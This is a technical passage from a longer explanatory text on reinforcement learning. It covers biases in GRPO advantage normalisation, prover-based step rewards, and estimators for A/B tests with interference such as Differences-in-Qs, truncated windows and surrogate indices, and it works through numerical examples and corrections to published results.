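A larger group reduces only part of this noise. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, as the group grows, the update becomes as accurate as one computed with the true value of the prompt, but it still doesn't use the value of any later prefix. In small groups the average is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.125 for 16 responses and a success rate of one half. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that, because of this error, a response below the true average can get a positive score if rewards are graded rather than 0 or 1.

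Some systems drop groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the average reward in the remaining groups is then higher than the true success rate for prompts with a success rate below one half. With eight responses and a success rate of 0.1, the average is 0.176. For a single prompt and unscaled rewards, dropping these groups changes the average size of the update but not its direction, because they would have contributed nothing to it.

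Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct response gets a score of 3.87 if it is the only correct one in a group of 16, but 1 if half the group is correct. A lone correct response therefore gets a large boost even if its reasoning was poor.

The division also changes what the algorithm maximises. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and a large group, it divides the slope of $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The result is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a function that rises steeply near 0 and 1. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 3% and lowers it on another from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the sum of the transformed rates rises by 0.05. Even with exact values and tiny steps, a guarantee that this objective improves would not guarantee that the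 average success rate improves.

The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, as the objective in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token wrong answer. Some later versions omit this division.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, looked for more informative scores within a response. They divide a maths solution into steps, one per line, and score each step by how much it changes the success rate of a separate prover policy $\mu$. The total score of a step is

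$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the prover.

Using the model as its own prover would only increase the step size. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so both give advantages near zero. One prover takes the best of $K$ attempts by the model. If the model's success rate is 0.3 after one step and 0.6 after a different step, the best of 4 attempts succeeds with probability 0.76 and 0.97 respectively, while the best of 32 almost always succeeds after either step.

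Their theorem says that a small update improves the model by an amount proportional to the variance of the prover's advantages plus the average product of the two policies' advantages. The proof reverses a sign partway through. Applying the performance difference lemma directly, with the same small exponential update, gives a gain proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(A^\pi)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\pi A^\mu\big].$$

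The first term is the variance of the model's own advantages, and the prover's variance does not appear. Suppose the model chooses between two steps with equal probability. Its advantages for them are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and the prover's are $-0.2$ and $+0.2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the published condition gives $0.04 - 0.02 = 0.02$, an improvement. The lemma gives $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$, a loss from this choice. It is therefore not enough for the prover's advantages to distinguish clearly between steps. They must also tend to be higher for the steps that help the model.

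The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Setlur and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition maths problems. Searching for solutions with the combined scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete answers with a model that predicts correctness. They also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. Using the combined scores there gave over 7% higher test accuracy than rewarding final answers alone, and training needed about a sixth of the samples.

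Using advantages instead of plain values also mattered. Rewarding steps by the prover's success rate, instead of the change in it, taught the model to begin every solution by rephrasing the problem. A strong prover succeeds just as often after this step as before it, so the success rate is high but the step's advantage is zero.

The smallest model was the best prover in the reinforcement-learning runs, even for training the 9-billion-parameter model. The models it was helping to train soon surpassed it, but the scores it gave continued to improve them.

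## Measuring long-run effects with short experiments

Companies that run online services have to predict long-run effects when they test a change, such as a new price or a different ranking of search results. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version (the treatment) and the rest the existing one (the control). Comparing the two groups is reliable if users do not affect one another, but they often do. For example, a customer who books a holiday home leaves one fewer for the next customer, whichever version that customer sees.

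*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) models such a test as a Markov decision process. Each customer's arrival is a time step, the state includes the homes still available, and the two actions are treatment and control. Always treating and never treating are two policies, and the company wants to know the full difference in return between them.

The test data support two simpler comparisons of treated and untreated steps. The immediate reward difference compares only the rewards received at those steps. The action-value difference also includes later rewards, assuming that the test continues to assign treatment at random.

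### The two-state example as a trial

Suppose the treatment in the two-state example is to invest in Low and stay in High, and the control is the original policy, which stays in Low and harvests in High. The agent starts in Low and flips a fair coin at each step to choose between treatment and control. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

Treatment always leads to High and control to Low. The trial's policy is the earlier mixture of the two with $\alpha = 0.5$, so the agent makes 5.5 discounted visits to Low and 4.5 to High, or shares of 0.55 and 0.45.

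Treatment earns 1 less than control in Low and 0.5 less in High. The average immediate difference is $-0.775$, or $-7.75$ after multiplying by the horizon factor of 10, so the treatment looks harmful.

To find the action values, we first need the state values under the coin-tossing policy, which are 15.125 in Low and 17.375 in High. In Low, treatment is worth $0.9 \times 17.375 = 15.64$ and control is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 15.125 = 14.61$. The same calculation for High completes the table:

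| Measurement | Difference in Low | Difference in High | Total over the trial's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −0.5 | −7.75 |
| Action value | +1.025 | +1.525 | +12.5 |

Starting from Low, always treating has value 22.5 and never treating has value 10, so the true effect is $+12.5$. The action-value difference equals this effect, even though the agent never follows either policy for long.

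### Why the match is exact here

By the earlier formula for mixtures, the return from Low with treatment probability $p$ is

$$J(p) = 10 + 8p + 4.5p^2.$$

Johari, Peng and Xing (2025) show in *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* that the average action-value difference in a fair-coin trial is the slope of the return at $p = 1/2$. Here the slope is $8 + 9 \times 0.5 = 12.5$. This equals $J(1) - J(0)$ exactly because the return is quadratic in $p$, and a quadratic's slope at the midpoint of an interval equals its average slope over that interval.

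The performance difference lemma gives another explanation. Applying it from the trial's policy to each of the two pure policies shows that the true effect is the sum of the action-value differences, with each state's difference weighted by the average of the two policies' discounted visits to that state. Always treating makes 1 discounted visit to Low and 9 to High, while never treating makes 10 to Low and none to High. The averages are 5.5 for Low and 4.5 for High, the same as in the trial.

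This coincidence depends on the next state being determined by the action alone. It fails in the earlier pit problem, where an agent that has jumped in can never get out. The old policy waits at the edge and would rest in the pit, while the new one jumps and then digs. Suppose the treatment uses the new policy's action only on a share $\alpha$ of steps, and a fair coin again assigns treatment or control:

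| Share α | True effect | Immediate difference | Action-value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −6.36 | −9.34 |
| 0.1 | +0.053 | +0.379 | −0.049 |
| 0.01 | +0.0835 | +0.0914 | +0.0831 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.01, the action-value difference is within 0.5% of the true effect. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, it has the wrong sign, though its error is still less than a third of the immediate difference's error. As with the earlier guarantee for mixtures, accuracy depends on whether the change is small compared with $1-\gamma$.

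Unequal assignment adds another error. Many companies give a new version to only a small share of users at first. With $p = 0.1$ in the two-state example, the slope is 8.9 rather than 12.5. Johari and colleagues describe a correction that keeps the trial's transitions but swaps the weights on treatment and control when averaging later rewards. The expected later rewards are then 0.1 in Low and 2.55 in High, and the estimate is 12.5 again.

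### The Differences-in-Qs estimator

Farias and colleagues call their method Differences-in-Qs, after Q, the usual symbol for action values. It subtracts the average estimated action value on untreated steps from the average on treated steps. They developed it for the average reward per step.

Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions under treatment and control. The naive estimator, which compares immediate rewards, can have an error proportional to $\delta$, and the true effect may be no larger than that. Farias and colleagues prove that the error of Differences-in-Qs is at most proportional to $\delta^2$. The constant of proportionality is larger when the system's past states affect its future states for longer.

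The simplest example is a single rental home. At each step, a customer arrives with probability 0.5 if the home is free, and the tenant leaves with probability 0.5 if it is occupied. The treatment raises the chance that an arriving customer books from 0.5 to 0.6. Always treating raises the rate of new bookings from 0.1667 to 0.1875 per step, a gain of 0.0208. The naive estimate is 0.0323, which is 55% too high because it leaves out the bookings lost when later customers find the home occupied.

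Differences-in-Qs gives 0.02081, about 0.1% below the true gain. Farias and colleagues give an approximation that would put the error at 3.3%, but the exact error is roughly the square of that fraction. With a fair coin, the $\delta^2$ error term is also proportional to the difference in immediate rewards. In the rental example, this difference shrinks with $\delta$, so the error is of order $\delta^3$.

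To make the estimator still more accurate, one can treat the action-value differences as rewards in a new problem, compute new action values from them, and add the result as a correction. Each further correction removes a higher-order error, but estimating the correction adds noise.

### Why not use an unbiased estimator?

Off-policy evaluation, which includes the reweighting of old data described earlier, can use the trial's data to estimate the return of each pure policy without bias. The drawback, as before, is that a few observations can get very large weights.

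Farias and colleagues show that, with $N$ rental homes instead of one, the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with $N$. The variance of Differences-in-Qs grows in proportion to $N$, and that of the naive estimator stays bounded. Accepting a small bias can therefore greatly reduce the total error.

The methods were compared in 100 simulated trials with 5,000 homes and a true effect of 1.5%. The unbiased methods were the noisiest. The naive estimator was the least noisy but had one of the largest biases. Differences-in-Qs had the lowest bias and, at every trial length, a lower root-mean-square error than the alternatives. A design that randomises both customers and homes can do better when demand far exceeds supply.

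A harder test used a ride-hailing simulator of Manhattan with about 300,000 requests and 7,000 drivers a day. Three treatments each made the dispatcher more willing to send an empty car instead of one already carrying passengers. Their true effects were $+0.5\%$, $-0.9\%$ and $-4.6\%$. In 50 simulated trials of each treatment, Differences-in-Qs was the only method whose average estimate had the right sign for all three. It did so even though its value model used only the number of drivers at each occupancy level, an approximation that the bias theorem does not cover.

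Farias and colleagues also propose using the idea in policy optimisation, with a modified objective that keeps the old policy's transitions, as TRPO's does, but uses the new policy's rewards. In the two-state example, this objective predicts the whole gain of 12.5 for the full switch from Low, instead of 8. It requires evidence about the reward for staying in High, which the old policy never collects from Low. They prove that the modified objective has a smaller worst-case error when different actions lead to similar next states.

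### Use on a video platform

*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The experiment tested whether high-definition livestreams would make viewers spend more time on the app. Douyin had to assign the feature by creator, so a viewer could see streams with and without it in the same session, and these streams competed for the viewer's time.

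For example, suppose a viewer has 30 minutes and watches each treated video for 20 minutes and each control video for 15, stopping early if time runs out. Treating the first video adds 5 minutes to its viewing time but takes 5 minutes from the second. The naive estimate is a gain of 5 minutes (the paper prints 2.5), but the true gain is zero. Differences-in-Qs also gives zero, because the total time remaining does not depend on which version comes next.

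The Douyin version replaces each estimated action value with the sum of the viewer's observed rewards from that video until the end of the session, so it can be computed without knowing the viewer's state. This works for short sessions, but the sum includes many rewards that the video did not affect, which adds noise. Suppose every step yields a reward of exactly 1 and the treatment has no effect. Over 1,000 steps with fair-coin assignment, the naive estimate has a standard deviation of 0.06, while an estimate based on all later rewards has one of 36.5.

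Subtracting a prediction of the later rewards removes much of this noise. The prediction can be wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the assignment probabilities are known. In the Douyin simulations, subtracting the prediction reduced the variance by 95%.

Farias and colleagues implemented the estimator on Douyin's experimentation platform. They report that it reduced the mean squared error by 99% compared with the best existing alternative, and that the naive estimator's bias was at least nine times the true effect. Both figures come from a large simulator, where the true effect is known. The figures support the method under the simulator's model of viewers, but do not measure its accuracy in live tests.

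Measuring the uncertainty is also difficult because many viewers see the same creator. One option is to redraw the assignments repeatedly and recalculate the estimate, but a single redraw took about 12 hours on Douyin's cluster. Farias and colleagues instead rewrite the estimate as a sum with one term per creator and calculate its variance directly. (Their printed formula for this variance has a minus sign where it needs a plus. As printed, it would give zero for any fair-coin test.)

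Later papers apply the estimator to other systems with shared states. *A Simple Model to Estimate Sharing Effects in Social Networks* (2024) uses it for chains of users who pass content on to one another, and *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) uses it for waiting times and queue lengths.

### How long to follow each action

Real systems change with the time of day and the season, so a value learned in the morning may be wrong by the evening. Johari and colleagues add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps after each assignment instead of learning values. When the number of steps is zero, this method gives the naive estimator.

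In the two-state example, it is enough to count rewards for one step beyond the treated one. Treatment lowers the immediate reward by 0.775 on average, but it leads to High instead of Low, where the next reward is 2.25 higher under the coin-tossing policy. The discounted gain is $0.9 \times 2.25 = 2.025$, so the net difference is 1.25 per step, or 12.5 in total. Longer sums add only noise, because the coin decides where the agent goes after that next step.

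In general, a longer sum captures more delayed effects but has a higher variance. Johari and colleagues simulated a two-state problem with changing transition probabilities over 5,000 steps and averaged the results over systems with different memories:

| Later steps included | Mean absolute error, as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 49% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 47% |
| all | 11,610% |

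Another simulation, based on real data, covered four weeks of arrivals at a hospital emergency department. The naive estimator and the stationary version of Differences-in-Qs were both substantially biased. Including four or five later steps brought the estimate close to the truth.

The number of later steps also affects how reliable the confidence intervals are. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94.6% of trials with five later steps, but in only 2% with two and 79% with seven. The intervals account for random noise but not for bias, so a badly chosen window can produce a narrow interval that misses the true effect. Johari and colleagues suggest starting with no later steps and adding more until the estimate changes little compared with its standard error. This rule could stop too early if an effect appears only after a long delay.

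### Surrogate indices

Some effects take longer to appear than any reasonable trial can last. A subscription service may test a feature for a week but care about revenue over the next year and a half. Tracking actions during the trial cannot reveal consequences that occur after it ends.

Susan Athey and colleagues introduced a common solution, the surrogate index. It uses historical data to predict the long-run outcome from several short-run measurements, then compares the predictions for treated and control users. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners also use the name for simpler rules, such as multiplying the short-run effect on a metric by a fixed conversion factor. In the two-state example, no positive factor could turn the immediate difference of $-7.75$ into the true gain.

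*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method:

- **Unconfoundedness:** in the trial, assignment is as good as random once the analyst accounts for users' earlier characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** once the analyst knows the short-run measurements and earlier characteristics, the treatment says nothing more about the long-run outcome.
- **Comparability:** the same short-run measurements predict the same long-run outcome in the historical data and in the trial.

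Surrogacy is a strong assumption when the treatment will be permanent. Suppose the agent in the two-state example follows the treatment from Low for $n$ steps, and the analyst predicts its later rewards from the state it has reached. If the historical data come from the control policy, the index gives each state its value under that policy, 10 for Low and 12 for High. The predicted effect is

$$12.5 - 13 \times 0.9^n,$$

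which is 0.8 after one step, 7.97 after ten and 10.9 after twenty. These are the gains from the temporary changes in the proof of the improvement theorem, so they are too low for a permanent one. Knowing the state is not enough to predict the return without also knowing which policy comes next.

*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) uses methods from reinforcement learning to estimate the effects of treatments that continue beyond the experiment. Much of the earlier work on sequences of treatments covers only the period in the data.

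Hidden causes can also bias the index. People with more free time may both watch more videos and keep their subscriptions for longer. More watching would then predict better retention in historical data, even if a feature that increases watching does not improve retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a treatment may even raise short-run engagement and lower long-run retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. More short-run measurements can capture more of the treatment's effects, but they do not necessarily remove the bias from hidden causes.

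The index has still worked well in some applications. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with those based on actual revenue over 18 months. The two estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable once the index included more than the first month of data. The index was also more useful than short-run revenue alone, since choosing whom to target by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

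*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) uses tests at Netflix to evaluate whether the index leads to good launch decisions. It concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighs the lower reliability of each result. A method can lead to good decisions even if it misjudges the size of individual effects, as long as it identifies enough of the good changes.

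Differences-in-Qs works only if the important consequences of each action appear during the trial, but it needs no historical relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes. A surrogate index can cover consequences that appear much later, but it relies on such a relationship to predict them.

### Estimating only the differences between policies

A company with many candidate policies may only need to find the best one, so measuring the differences between their returns directly might require less data than measuring each return. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these differences are enough to identify the best policy.

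In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees a situation and chooses one action, which does not affect the situation that comes next. Any two policies therefore face the same mix of situations, and the learner can compare them by studying only the situations where their choices differ.

In a Markov decision process, the learner also has to know how often the agent reaches those situations. Narang and colleagues show this with a two-step problem in which two policies take the same first action. It leads to state A with probability $2\varepsilon$, to state B with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise to a state where the policies behave alike. One policy earns 1 in A and nothing in B, and the other does the reverse. Their returns therefore differ by $\varepsilon$.

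The learner needs few runs to study the rewards in A and B, because other first actions lead there directly. But to find the better policy, it must also learn that the shared first action reaches A more often than B. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that action reaches A or B in only 3% of runs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of runs needed to learn the reward differences does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but any method that reliably finds the better policy needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon = 100$ runs. The bound for methods that estimate each policy's return separately is of order $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ runs.

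Their algorithm, PERP, achieves most of the saving by measuring one reference policy first. It runs that policy to learn which states it visits, then estimates how each other policy departs from it. The cost of measuring the reference policy depends on

$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\Big[\big(Q_h^\pi(s_h,\pi(s_h)) - Q_h^\pi(s_h,\bar\pi(s_h))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the reference policy and $\pi$ is a candidate. Without the square, this would be the second form of the performance difference lemma, with the candidate's action values and the reference policy's visits. The square appears because the cost depends on the variance of the estimate. If the two policies' actions have the same long-run value in a state, the learner does not need to know how often the reference policy goes there.

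In the two-step example, the sum is $3\varepsilon$, and dividing by the squared difference in returns gives a number of samples of order $1/\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. Narang and colleagues prove that the leading terms of their bound are never larger than the corresponding bound for estimating every policy separately. But PERP has to go through every candidate policy, so they think it requires too much computation for most practical applications.
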